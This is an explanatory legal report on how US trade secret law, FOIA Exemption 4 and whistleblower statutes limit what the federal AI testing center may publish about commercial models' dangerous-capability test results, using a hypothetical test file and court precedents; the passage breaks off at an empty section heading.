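# Trade secret and confidentiality law as a limit on publishing government AI test results

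## What a government test produces and which laws govern its release

Trade secret and confidentiality law in the United States restricts what federal officials may publish about the commercial AI models they test. With the companies' cooperation, these officials learn things outsiders cannot, such as how well an unreleased model breaks into computer networks or how much it would help someone make a chemical weapon. The companies keep the same information from their rivals, and most of it never reaches the public. Agencies withhold some of it because the law requires them to, in one case with a criminal penalty for disclosure, and some by a choice they could reverse. Which results an agency must withhold depends on several statutes, a line of court decisions and the agreements with the companies. Congress wrote none of the main statutes with AI models in mind.

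### Who does the testing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests commercial AI models for the US government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute after a 2023 executive order on AI. Its first agreements, made with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, provided for access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI and stay inside NIST (NIST, 2025). By November 2026 it had been renamed again, according to its NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. This report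 uses the name CAISI because the office's agreements with the five developers below predate that change.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put the US center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research, though NIST still lists new draft guidance from the center.

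As of spring 2026, five American developers let CAISI test their models under access agreements. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The older partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing on updated terms, according to a spokesperson cited in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. In late June, *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Meta as the last holdout among the major US developers.

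In a test, the developer gives CAISI's staff access to a model, often before any customer has it. The staff give the model questions and tasks chosen to bring out dangerous abilities, then score the results. The stated priorities are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. By May 2026 CAISI had finished more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST says developers frequently supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. A tester can learn little from a refusal about whether the model could have done the task. The scores may therefore describe a version that no customer will ever use, and outside researchers would struggle to reproduce them. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings, so many officials may see the same information.

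Developers take part voluntarily. Meta has not taken part, and Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that the administration was pressing the company to submit its models, which would probably be unnecessary if the government could order it to. An executive order of June 2026 set up a second voluntary track, run by national security agencies. According to Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), officials on this track measure a model's cyber abilities against a classified benchmark and ask participating developers for up to 30 days' access to the models that pass it, before those models go to a first circle of "trusted partners". Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this newer framework is voluntary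 in name only. Developers may well be under pressure to take part, but they are not legally compelled to. The government still gets the models by consent, under access agreements negotiated with each developer, and the terms of those agreements affect what it may later publish.

### A duty, a permission and a prohibition

Three legal positions are easy to run together here: a duty to disclose, a permission to withhold, and a prohibition on disclosure.

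The duty to release records comes from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which Congress passed in 1966. Almost anyone may ask a federal agency for its records without giving a reason, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. If the agency refuses, the requester can sue, and the agency must then justify its refusal to a judge. But FOIA covers only records that exist, so it doesn't require anyone to run a test or write up the result. The duty also mostly begins when someone asks. Agencies must post a few kinds of records without a request (final decisions in cases, policy statements, and records that many people have already requested). A report on one company's model is not, as such, among them, so CAISI does not violate FOIA merely by leaving a finished report unpublished.

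The government can be slow to disclose records even after someone files a request. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under FOIA for documents on the administration's voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September 2026. But the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

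An exemption is a permission. It lifts the duty to release and does nothing else. Four of the nine could plausibly come up over an AI test:

- Exemption 1, for classified national security information;
- Exemption 3, for records that some other statute protects;
- Exemption 4, for trade secrets and confidential business information;
- Exemption 5, for certain internal drafts and deliberations.

The carmaker Chrysler tried to stop the Defense Department from releasing reports about the company's workforce, arguing that material covered by Exemption 4 had to stay secret. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the exemptions allow an agency to refuse a request but do not require it to.

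When a law prohibits disclosure, an agency can't choose to publish. The broadest such prohibition is the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose certain business information unless some law authorizes the disclosure. Other statutes contain narrower bans, including the one that governs joint research between federal laboratories and companies. The rules on classified information also prohibit disclosure, for reasons unrelated to business. If the government has contracted to keep a developer's material confidential, publishing it breaches the contract even if no statute forbids publication, but the consequence is a legal claim against the agency rather than prosecution of the official.

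FOIA distinguishes between allowing an agency to withhold a record and prohibiting it from releasing one. Since a 2016 amendment, an agency may withhold an exempt record only if it foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if the law prohibits disclosure. Listing legal prohibition as a separate ground would be unnecessary if every exemption already prohibited disclosure.

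Suppose an official with authority to speak for CAISI wants to post a test result on its website, and nobody has requested it. FOIA doesn't require her to release the result, and a FOIA exemption wouldn't by itself prevent her from publishing it. She has to find out whether the Trade Secrets Act covers the information, whether another statute bans its release, and whether CAISI has committed to keeping it private. If none of these applies, trade secret and confidentiality law leaves her free to publish, and any decision to withhold the result is a matter of policy. Describing results as "exempt under FOIA" therefore explains why an agency can refuse a request for them, but not why it couldn't publish them voluntarily.

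Exemptions and prohibitions are easy to confuse because the same information often falls under both. Courts have read FOIA's Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act to cover much the same material, so when the exemption allows an agency to withhold a company's secrets from a requester, the Act usually requires it to. Where no exemption applies, FOIA requires release on request. Because the law authorizes any release that FOIA requires, the official who makes it commits no crime under the Trade Secrets Act.

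These prohibitions bind officials, so a developer can still publish its own secrets or consent to the government publishing them. For instance, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) refers readers to the two companies' own blog posts for the security improvements that followed from CAISI's work.

### Trade secrets and confidential commercial information

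Exemption 4 covers two kinds of information, and the difference between them matters for AI tests.

A trade secret is valuable know-how that a business uses and keeps to itself. Courts applying FOIA have used two definitions, both described in Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 4*. The older, broader one covers any information that a business uses and that gives it an edge over competitors who lack it. In 1983 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, adopted a narrower one. It requires the secret to be something like a formula or process, to result from innovation or substantial effort, and to bear directly on how the company makes what it sells.

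The choice of definition decided part of the 1983 case. A consumer group had asked the Food and Drug Administration for health and safety data from clinical studies. The lower court, using the broad definition, had treated the data as trade secrets. The D.C. Circuit held that they were not, because their connection to the production process was "tangential at best". Similarly, an AI safety test score shows what a model can do, not how to build one. This is only an analogy, however, and a developer could reply that detailed scores reveal something about how the model was trained.

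Exemption 4 also protects confidential commercial information that does not qualify as a trade secret. This wider category covers business information that a company or other outside party has supplied to the government and that its owner keeps private. Courts have counted revenue, service prices and leases as commercial or financial. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court made the category easier to satisfy by dropping the requirement to show that release would cause competitive harm.

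The information must also come from outside the federal government. This is fairly easy to check for a company's sales figures but much harder for a score that federal staff measured on the company's model.

### A hypothetical test file

Suppose a developer gives CAISI early access to a model it plans to release in two months. When the testing ends, CAISI's file on the model holds six items. The following sections apply each legal rule to these items.

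- (a) *The model's weights and design details, which the developer handed over.* Weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training produces and that determine what the model does. A rival with the weights and the design could run the model without having paid to train it. Many tests need only remote access, so a real file might well contain no weights, but they are the clearest example of a valuable secret.
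- (b) *The developer's own unpublished scores.* The company ran these tests in-house and shared the results with CAISI, perhaps so that the two sides could compare notes.
- (c) *The scores the government measured.* CAISI's staff designed or chose the tests, ran them and did the marking, on a model that they could reach only because the developer let them.
- (d) *The government's test questions and methods.* CAISI may use the same set on several companies' models. It has a reason to keep the questions back that has nothing to do with anyone's trade secrets: once they are public, developers can train on them, deliberately or not, and the scores stop meaning much.
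- (e) *A one-sentence finding that the model passes a danger threshold.* For example: "With its safeguards removed, this model can break into a well-defended corporate network without human help, which puts it above the threshold for severe cyber risk." The sentence contains no score and no method. It is probably what the public would most want to know, and what the developer would least like to see in print before a launch.
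- (f) *The developer's name and the planned release date.* Outsiders already know which companies have access agreements. They may not know that this model exists, or when it is due.

The legal treatment of each item depends heavily on where it came from. The weights, the in-house scores and the release date came from the developer, which can easily state a claim to secrecy over them, though a court might not accept it. The test questions are the government's own if CAISI wrote them. The measured scores and the danger finding are harder to classify. Both are capability findings, meaning government conclusions about what a tested model can do. Federal employees produced them, but could do so only because a company let them test its model.

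## The Trade Secrets Act: the criminal ban on officials

Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal criminal statute (18 U.S.C. 1905), an official who publishes the wrong item from that file could lose her job and spend up to a year in prison.

Congress created the Trade Secrets Act in 1948 by merging three older laws on taxes and trade, whose history the Supreme Court traced in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown*. The oldest, from 1864, barred revenue officers from disclosing what they learned about businesses. Those officers could enter a firm and read its books, and one congressman worried about letting "every little petty officer" look into private affairs. The other two laws applied to the Tariff Commission and to a bureau of the Commerce Department, now CAISI's parent department. The Commerce law had neither a criminal penalty nor an exception for disclosures "authorized by law", but the merged Act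 has both.

### The elements of the offense

The Act binds every officer and employee of the United States, including CAISI's federal staff and any evaluators from other agencies. The full text, which appears in TRAC's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, also covers a few people outside the federal payroll, including employees whom a company has assigned to an agency under a federal exchange program. That could matter to a small office that wants engineers from industry. The Act doesn't mention contractors in general, so if an outside firm helped CAISI run a test, its duty of confidentiality would probably come from its contract rather than from section 1905.

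An official commits the offense if she "publishes, divulges, discloses, or makes known" covered information "in any manner or to any extent". This includes remarks in private conversation as well as press releases. Even a one-sentence summary of a secret report counts, because it makes part of the report known.

The information must have reached her through her work. It may have come in a report or record that a company filed with the agency, or "by reason of any examination or investigation" that the agency made. On a plain reading, the quoted phrase covers a score that CAISI's staff measured on a developer's model. Unlike Exemption 4, the Act does not require the information to have come from outside the federal government.

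The Act covers much more than trade secrets. It applies to information that "concerns or relates to" the "trade secrets, processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus" of any person or company. It also covers their identity, their confidential statistical data, and the amount or source of their income, profits, losses or spending. The word "confidential" qualifies only the statistical data. Read literally, the Act would make it a crime for an inspector to tell a friend which company's factory she had visited.

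*Protection Of Government Property*, an archived page of the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, describes a requirement beyond the bare text of the statute, drawn from *United States v. Wallington*, a 1989 appeals court decision. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the information was confidential, meaning that agency policy, a regulation or a law forbade its disclosure. An official who honestly believed that a score was already public would not be guilty, though that belief would be much harder to claim if she had just read a memo telling her not to release it. The manual also discourages prosecution under section 1905 when an official released records in a good-faith effort to comply with FOIA.

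A conviction brings a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. The maximum fine was $1,000 until 1996, when Congress replaced that figure with a reference to the general federal schedule of fines. Under that schedule, the maximum for an individual is $100,000 for an offense of this grade. The Act also provides that the offender "shall be removed from office or employment", so removal is mandatory.

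Prosecutions seem to be rare. TRAC, a Syracuse University center that tracks federal enforcement, lists two under the section in fiscal year 2026 and gives no figure for convictions. It doesn't describe the cases, and they may not have involved a company's secrets, because the section also covers income tax returns. A government lawyer who advises against publishing a test result is therefore probably less worried about prosecution than about a civil suit in which the developer argues that publication would violate the Act.

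### What counts as "authorized by law"

*Chrysler* was a suit of that kind. The carmaker sold to the government, so it had to file reports on its affirmative action programs and the make-up of its workforce. In May 1975 the Defense Logistics Agency, which monitored Chrysler's employment practices, told the company that outsiders had requested two documents about its assembly plant in Newark, Delaware. Chrysler objected. The agency decided to release them anyway, and Chrysler sued on the day set for the release. The company later added a similar dispute over its plant in Hamtramck, Michigan.

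The agency relied on Labor Department rules that made contractors' reports available to the public, even where FOIA exempted them, if disclosure served the public interest, did not impede the agency's work and broke no other law. The trial court still ruled that the agency had to withhold some of the material, namely tables showing how many people held each job title. The appeals court threw out that judgment because it considered the rules themselves to be "law" that authorized the release.

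A unanimous Supreme Court held that they did not, but it also rejected the broadest argument on each side. It held that a properly made substantive regulation has the force of law, rejecting Chrysler's argument that agency regulations were not "law" within the meaning of the Act. It found nothing in the Act's history to support a narrower meaning. The Court also rejected the government's argument that the Act was only an "antileak" statute that did not bind agency heads, because any release an agency head approved would then be lawful, whatever Congress had said. So neither the director of CAISI nor the Secretary of Commerce can make a disclosure lawful by approving it.

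A regulation authorizes disclosure, on the Court's reasoning, if it meets three conditions:

- It is substantive, meaning that it affects people's rights and obligations and does not merely organize the agency's own work.
- It rests on a power that Congress gave the agency, and a court can reasonably conclude that Congress had rules of this kind in view.
- The agency made it by the procedure for binding rules, which normally means publishing a proposal and inviting comments.

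The Labor Department's rules met only the first condition. They rested on an executive order against job discrimination, and none of the statutes that might have supported the order dealt with publishing business secrets. Neither FOIA nor 5 U.S.C. 301 supplied the missing authority. FOIA's duty to disclose does not cover exempt records, and section 301 is a "housekeeping" statute that lets department heads manage their records. The department had also skipped the required notice and comment. The Court did not require Congress to mention disclosure expressly, but it held that a power to collect information does not always include the power to publish it.

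The same reasoning would apply if the President ordered CAISI to publish every danger finding. The order would not protect an official who published information the Act covers unless it rested on a statute that contemplated releasing company information. CAISI would need a regulation that met all three conditions, or a direct instruction from Congress.

Chrysler also wanted to sue under the Trade Secrets Act itself, but the Court refused. Courts seldom read a private right to sue into a criminal statute, and nothing in section 1905 suggested that Congress had meant to create one. Chrysler also didn't need that right, because the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies, already allows a court to set aside an agency decision that is contrary to law, which includes a decision to release information in violation of section 1905. A developer can therefore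 ask a judge to stop such a release, though it can't sue under the Trade Secrets Act or force a prosecutor to charge anyone.

### Why a wider Exemption 4 means a wider crime

The justices sent the case back without deciding whether Chrysler's documents fell within the Act, or how the Act's coverage compared with that of Exemption 4. The D.C. Circuit made that comparison in *CNA Financial Corp. v. Donovan* (1987). The group Women Employed had requested the affirmative action plans and workforce reports of three affiliated insurance companies, and the Labor Department proposed to release most of this material. The government's lawyers argued that the Act was no broader than the three older laws combined. Under that reading, some business information would fall within Exemption 4 but outside the Act, and agencies could choose to release it.

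After a long study of the Act's history, the court disagreed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *CNA Financial Corporation, et al., Petitioners v. Ann McLaughlin*, a brief filed with the Supreme Court in 1988, quotes the court's conclusion that the Act is "at least co-extensive" with Exemption 4. An agency therefore may not release anything within the exemption unless a valid regulation or another law authorizes it. In a 1995 contracting dispute, *McDonnell Douglas Corporation v. Sheila E. Widnall*, the same court repeated that once a company shows its material falls within Exemption 4, the government is "precluded from releasing" it.

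So when courts widen Exemption 4, they also widen the criminal ban. The insurance companies lost their case because the Labor Department had reasonably found that release would not cause them substantial competitive harm. The exemption required such harm until *Argus Leader*. The same reports might well qualify for the exemption today if the companies kept them private. An official who had to release them in 1987 might now commit a crime by doing so, although Congress has not changed the Act's description of covered information since 1948.

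The rule is less secure than its age suggests. As the Justice Department pointed out in its brief, *CNA* did not raise the question of whether the Act bars the release of Exemption 4 material, because the reports fell outside the exemption. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, has suggested a different interpretation. *CNA* was also a civil case, so a criminal conviction would still need proof of the knowledge that *Wallington* requires. But the D.C. Circuit has kept to the rule, and a developer can sue a federal agency in Washington, so CAISI's lawyers would be unwise to ignore it.

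The words "at least" also leave room for the Act to cover more than Exemption 4 does. In a footnote to *Chrysler*, the justices predicted that such a gap would seldom matter, because the two provisions use similar language. It could matter for AI tests, because a score that federal staff measured fits the Act's words about examinations more easily than the exemption's words about information obtained from a person. If no FOIA exemption covers the score, FOIA requires its release on request, and that duty also authorizes an official to release it. It is less clear whether the official may release the score before anyone asks, so a cautious one might wait for a request. Releasing an internal draft would be harder to justify, because Exemption 5 could remove both the duty to release it and the authorization that comes with that duty.

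*CNA* also held that the Act is not an Exemption 3 statute. Exemption 3 covers another secrecy law only if that law leaves the agency no discretion, sets particular criteria for withholding, or refers to particular types of matters. The court found that the Trade Secrets Act did none of these, because agencies could still adopt regulations that permitted disclosure and the Act's coverage was too "oceanic" to reflect a judgment by Congress about any particular type of information. An agency therefore can't refuse a FOIA request by citing the Act alone. It has to show that an exemption such as Exemption 4 applies.

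### An employee who discloses a danger

Suppose CAISI decides not to publish the finding that the model passes a danger threshold, and one of the testers tells a reporter. A federal whistleblower statute may protect her job. It forbids an agency to punish an employee for disclosing what she reasonably believes is evidence of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The finding might qualify, although CAISI could reply that a model nobody can yet use poses no specific danger. But the statute does not protect a public disclosure that is "specifically prohibited by law", or one that reveals information an executive order keeps secret for national defense or foreign affairs. Congress has also exempted several intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, so an evaluator on loan from one of them could not rely on the statute.

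The U.S. Supreme Court considered the meaning of "specifically prohibited by law" in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015). Robert MacLean was a federal air marshal based in Las Vegas. In July 2003, a few days after a briefing on a plot to hijack passenger planes, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) canceled all overnight missions from the city until early August. A supervisor told him that the agency wanted to save money on hotels. MacLean called the inspector general's office, and when an agent there said that nothing could be done, he told a reporter. The TSA reversed its decision within 24 hours of the story. It fired him in 2006, after he admitted being the source.

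By seven votes to two, the Court held that no "law" had prohibited his disclosure. TSA regulations did prohibit it, but the Court read "law" in the whistleblower statute to mean only statutes. The government cited *Chrysler*, where the same word had included regulations. The Court agreed that it had, but distinguished the case because the whistleblower statute uses both "law" and "law, rule, or regulation" in a single sentence, so "law" alone must mean something narrower. The statute behind the TSA's regulations didn't prohibit the disclosure either, because it only told the agency to write rules.

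After *MacLean*, the tester would keep her protection even if a NIST regulation or an access agreement forbade her disclosure. The Trade Secrets Act is a greater threat to her because Congress enacted that ban itself. In *Kent v. General Services Administration* (1993), the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, held that the Act is a specific prohibition. The Federal Circuit, which reviews the board's decisions, agreed in its 2013 ruling on MacLean's case (FindLaw, *Robert J. MacLean, Petitioner, v. Department of Homeland Security, Respondent*), calling the Act "extremely detailed and comprehensive" and placing it "squarely" within the exception.

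The Federal Circuit made that remark only for comparison, in a case about a different statute, and MacLean himself had drawn the contrast. The Supreme Court did not decide how specific a prohibition has to be. *CNA* would also help the tester. The D.C. Circuit found there that the Trade Secrets Act was far too sweeping to meet the terms of Exemption 3, and the Senate report on the whistleblower law describes a specific prohibition in nearly the same terms. It is hard to see how the Act can be "oceanic" under one statute and "extremely detailed" under another with much the same test. But she would have to win that argument against the board's own precedent, after losing her job. Even if she won, she could still be prosecuted, because the whistleblower statute restricts only personnel actions.

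All of this assumes that the Trade Secrets Act covers what she disclosed. If neither the Act nor any other statute forbids the disclosure, the exception for prohibited disclosures does not apply.

Going to an inspector general is much safer. The law protects an employee who takes even prohibited information to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against federal workers, according to the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Prohibited Personnel Practice 8*. Her agency can't remove this protection with a nondisclosure agreement. Such agreements must state that they do not override employees' whistleblower rights, according to the board's *Prohibited Personnel Practice 13*.

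Legal protection did not spare scientists at the Food and Drug Administration from surveillance. Like CAISI's testers, they assessed companies' products before they reached the market. In 2007, six of them raised concerns within the agency about the safety of medical devices, and they later went to the department's inspector general, the White House and Congress, RAPS reported. The agency monitored staff computers and captured messages to Congress and to the Special Counsel. It did not renew the contract of the first reviewer it had monitored. The Special Counsel's office responded that the law explicitly authorizes all communications with the office. But the Trade Secrets Act also limits what an inspector general can publish about a developer, because an inspector general is a federal officer too.

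### Applying the Act to the test file

The weights and design details (item a) are trade secrets on any definition, so publishing them without the developer's consent would be a crime unless some law authorized it. The same rule probably covers the developer's own unpublished scores (item b). CAISI received them as a company record, they relate to the company's operations, and they are likely to fall within Exemption 4 if the developer keeps them private.

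If CAISI wrote the test questions and methods (d), the Act leaves it free to publish them, because they are not any company's processes or statistics. CAISI would need to take care with questions its staff had tailored to a developer's unreleased safeguards, because those questions could reveal how the safeguards work.

The developer's name and the release date (f) need separate answers. The Act's list includes "identity", but NIST names its partner companies in its own announcements, presumably with their agreement, and a name that the developer has already made public is hardly a secret. The Act probably does cover the existence and launch date of an unannounced model until the developer announces it, because both concern the company's operations and rivals would like to know them.

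The remaining items are the scores the government measured (c) and the danger finding (e). An official who wanted to publish them could argue that "processes", "operations" and "style of work" describe how a company runs its business, while these findings describe what a product can do. The developer would answer that "concerns or relates to" is broad, and that a result measured on a secret model reveals something about the secret. If the D.C. Circuit's formula governs, much of this dispute depends on Exemption 4, and on whether information that federal staff produced can count as obtained from the developer.

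The Act has no exception for public safety. If it covers the danger finding, an official who wants to warn hospitals about a threat needs legal authorization to disclose it, just as an official who wants to tip off a competitor would.

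## Exemption 4 after Argus Leader

Because the D.C. Circuit ties the criminal ban to Exemption 4, an official who wants to publish something about a developer's model has to know what "confidential" and "commercial" mean in the exemption. In 2019 the Supreme Court made it much easier to show that information is confidential. Two appeals courts have since required that the information also be commercial in a fairly strict sense.

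### From competitive harm to customary secrecy

FOIA does not define "confidential". At first, judges asked whether the government had promised secrecy, or whether the company would normally have kept the information to itself. The D.C. Circuit replaced those questions in *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), a dispute over the financial records of national park concession companies. It held that a company's information was confidential only if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to get necessary information in future, or cause "substantial harm to the competitive position" of the company. Other appeals courts adopted versions of this test. Some of them later also protected information whose release would make a government program less effective, according to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling in Food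 Marketing Institute* (2019).

The same court narrowed the test in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992). An industry consortium had voluntarily given the commission its safety reports on nuclear plants. The full court kept *National Parks*, mostly out of respect for precedent, but confined it to information that companies had to submit. Information that a company volunteered was confidential if it was of a kind the company would not customarily release to the public.

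Developers give CAISI access voluntarily, so in Washington the easier *Critical Mass* test would have covered their material from 1992 onward. The 2019 decision therefore changed less for AI testing than for agencies that compel companies to report. It did remove the risk that, if pressure on developers ever made testing compulsory in practice, their submissions would move to the harder test and they would have to prove competitive harm.

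In the case decided in 2019, the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture for the names and addresses of all stores in the food stamp program and each store's yearly food stamp sales from 2005 to 2010. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 stores but withheld the sales figures. At trial, its witnesses testified that grocery chains use models of shoppers' behavior to decide where to build, and that a rival's true sales figures would make those models more accurate. The newspaper didn't dispute that stores kept the figures private. The judge found that releasing the figures might do some competitive harm, but not "substantial" harm, and ordered the department to release them. When the department declined to appeal, a grocers' trade association, the Food Marketing Institute, took over the case and lost in the Eighth Circuit,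 the federal appeals court that covers South Dakota.

The Supreme Court reversed, six to three, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion began with the ordinary meaning of "confidential" in 1966, when Congress passed FOIA. Dictionaries of the period defined it as private or secret, and none mentioned competitive harm. The D.C. Circuit had drawn its competitive-harm requirement from legislative history, relying heavily on witness testimony at congressional hearings on a different bill that never passed. Gorsuch also saw no reason for the same word to mean one thing for compulsory submissions and something very different for voluntary ones, so the Court rejected the *Critical Mass* distinction as well.

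The majority rejected the newspaper's three fallback arguments. The newspaper first argued that "confidential commercial information" was an old legal term that implied competitive harm. But those words do not appear in the exemption in that order, and the newspaper could cite no case or treatise from before FOIA that gave the exemption's actual words that meaning. It next argued that Congress had accepted *National Parks* by using similar phrases in later statutes, but Congress had never reenacted Exemption 4 itself. Finally, it argued that courts should read exemptions narrowly. The majority replied that an exemption deserves a "fair reading", no wider and no narrower than its terms.

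Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor, agreed that the *National Parks* test was too strict, but he would still have required the agency to show genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests. He argued that FOIA exists to give people information they can't get elsewhere, so the fact that an owner keeps information secret is not enough reason to withhold it. Gorsuch dismissed this as a policy argument and pointed out that neither side had asked for such a test. Breyer's objection has some force for AI testing, because a developer that publishes little about its unreleased models meets the majority's test more easily than one that publishes more.

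The newspaper also argued that the grocers had nothing to gain from the appeal, because a win would only restore the department's discretion to withhold the figures, and it might release them anyway. The justices answered that the government had promised unequivocally not to release them. They did not mention the Trade Secrets Act, although the D.C. Circuit's reading of that Act would have left the department little discretion.

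### Whether the government must promise secrecy

The Court held that information is confidential "at least" when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The owner must keep the information private for the exemption to apply. The Court did not decide whether private information loses its protection when the government has made no such assurance, because the Department of Agriculture had long promised retailers that it would protect their figures.

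In October 2019 the Department of Justice advised agencies to consider both conditions until the courts settled the matter. An assurance can be express, in a letter, regulation or website notice, or implied, for instance by an agency's long history of protecting similar records. The department took this approach from *Department of Justice v. Landano*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision that refused to presume every FBI source had spoken in confidence but allowed judges to infer it from the circumstances. Under the guidance, information is not confidential if the agency told companies before they submitted it that it intended to publish it. CAISI could in principle give developers such a notice before a test, although a developer might then refuse to take part.

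Several courts have since held that an agency can withhold information without showing any assurance of confidentiality, according to CM Trade Law's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*. The D.C. Circuit has not decided the question. In June 2023 it ruled on a request for records that the Federal Aviation Administration had used to recertify Boeing's 737 Max after two fatal crashes. The requester did not claim that an assurance is always necessary, according to the Department of Justice's *Flyers Rts. Educ. Fund, Inc. v. FAA* (2023). It argued only that a company loses protection when the government has indicated that it will disclose the information, and it pointed to public promises of transparency about the plane. The court ruled for the agency. General promises of openness are therefore unlikely to remove protection from a developer's records, so CAISI would need to give specific notice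 that it will disclose them.

The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) suggested that *Argus Leader* might make companies more willing to give agencies information. That would help a testing program that depends on consent. The decision also makes it easier for agencies to withhold records about public dangers. *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*, a Michigan Law Review article, gives the 737 Max records as an example.

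### What counts as commercial

Unless it is a trade secret, confidential information must also be commercial or financial to fall within Exemption 4. The D.C. Circuit's fullest account of "commercial" is Judge Cornelia Pillard's opinion in *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2023). The watchdog group (CREW) had asked the Bureau of Prisons for records on its purchases of pentobarbital, the drug it used to execute 13 people between July 2020 and January 2021. The bureau withheld the names of its suppliers and testing laboratories, along with contract details that might identify them. It argued that the names were commercial because publishing them would expose the companies to harassment and lost business.

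The court rejected that reasoning. Information has to be commercial "in and of itself", meaning it must concern the exchange of goods or services or making a profit. Other FOIA exemptions refer to what disclosure would cause, such as an invasion of privacy, but Exemption 4 does not. Pillard also pointed out that if criticism that hurts a company's business were enough, an agency and its contractor could hide almost anything the public cared about by agreeing to keep it secret.

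She based this distinction on earlier cases. Courts had treated manufacturers' data on the safety of medical devices as commercial, along with the nuclear safety reports in *Critical Mass* and letters describing the weak points of the American lumber industry. They had found that records of owl sightings were not commercial, since the state agency that collected them could not legally sell them. They had reached the same conclusion about a scientist's research designs in a grant application and a list of employees eligible to vote in a union election.

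CREW won the appeal but gained little, because the loss led the bureau to find a better argument. In March 2024 the trial court held that the names were commercial after all, because they would reveal that the companies had sold a product or service to the government. According to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinion issued Mar. 31, 2024* (2024), the court also accepted that someone could identify the suppliers by cross-referencing the contract details with public information.

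In July 2025 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, ruled more favorably to requesters in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor*. A reporter and his employer, the Center for Investigative Reporting, had asked the Labor Department for federal contractors' workforce reports, which gave the number of employees in ten job categories, broken down by sex and by race or ethnicity. The department released the reports of contractors that did not object but withheld 16,755 reports from the 4,141 contractors that did. Judge Anthony Johnstone wrote for the court that information is commercial if someone made it to be bought and sold, or if it describes an exchange of goods or services for profit.

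The department argued that headcounts reveal how much a company can produce. Its example was Allied Universal, which sells hours of guarding and can sell only as many as its guards can work. The judges found the connection too indirect, because the number of guards is one factor among several and the reports did not include wages, schedules or overhead costs. The judges also said that competitive harm is neither necessary nor sufficient to make information commercial, and so rejected the trial judge's view that the information must have commercial value.

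That decision is now final. The Labor Department asked for more time to seek a rehearing but never sought one, and its deadline for going to the Supreme Court passed, according to NT Lakis' *Ninth Circuit Issues Mandate to Enforce Its Judgment*. On February 9, 2026, the trial court lifted its stay and approved a schedule for releasing the reports, according to the Department of Labor's (2026) final response to the reporter.

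*Chrysler* and *CNA* partly concerned reports of the same general kind. A court following the Ninth Circuit could decide such a case without considering competitive harm, because information that isn't commercial falls outside the exemption even if it is secret. The D.C. Circuit has not gone that far, but a requester can usually sue either in Washington or where she lives, so a Californian could sue at home to get the Ninth Circuit's rule. One suit over the government's reviews of advanced AI models is already in federal court in Washington, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

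### Trade secrets and product safety data

An agency can withhold a trade secret without showing that it is commercial or confidential, so a broad definition of "trade secret" would cover most of what the exemption protects. The D.C. Circuit avoided this in the clinical data case, *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA* (1983), by adopting a narrow definition that requires a "direct relationship" between the secret and production. According to the Department of Justice's guide to FOIA, the Tenth Circuit later adopted the same definition, reasoning that the older, broader one would leave nothing for the exemption's other category to cover.

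Under this definition courts have protected drug formulas, the amount of menthol in each cigarette brand, and blueprints for an aircraft first built in 1935. They have refused to protect descriptions of how a product performs. Among the closest precedents for an AI capability score is *Center for Auto Safety v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2001), in which the D.C. Circuit held that an airbag's features and performance were not trade secrets because they related "only to the end product" and not to how the manufacturer made it.

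A developer that loses the trade secret argument can still argue that its data are confidential commercial information, as the manufacturers did in *Public Citizen*. The court held that their clinical data were commercial because the data recorded the "health and safety experience" of their products and would help them win permission to sell. In 1983 the manufacturers also had to satisfy *National Parks*. After *Argus Leader* they would instead need to show only that they kept the data private and, perhaps, that the government had promised to do the same. *Public Citizen* favors the company on whether such data are commercial, the point that would matter most to a requester today, although the decision is often cited as a victory for access to safety data.

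### Foreseeable harm and separable parts

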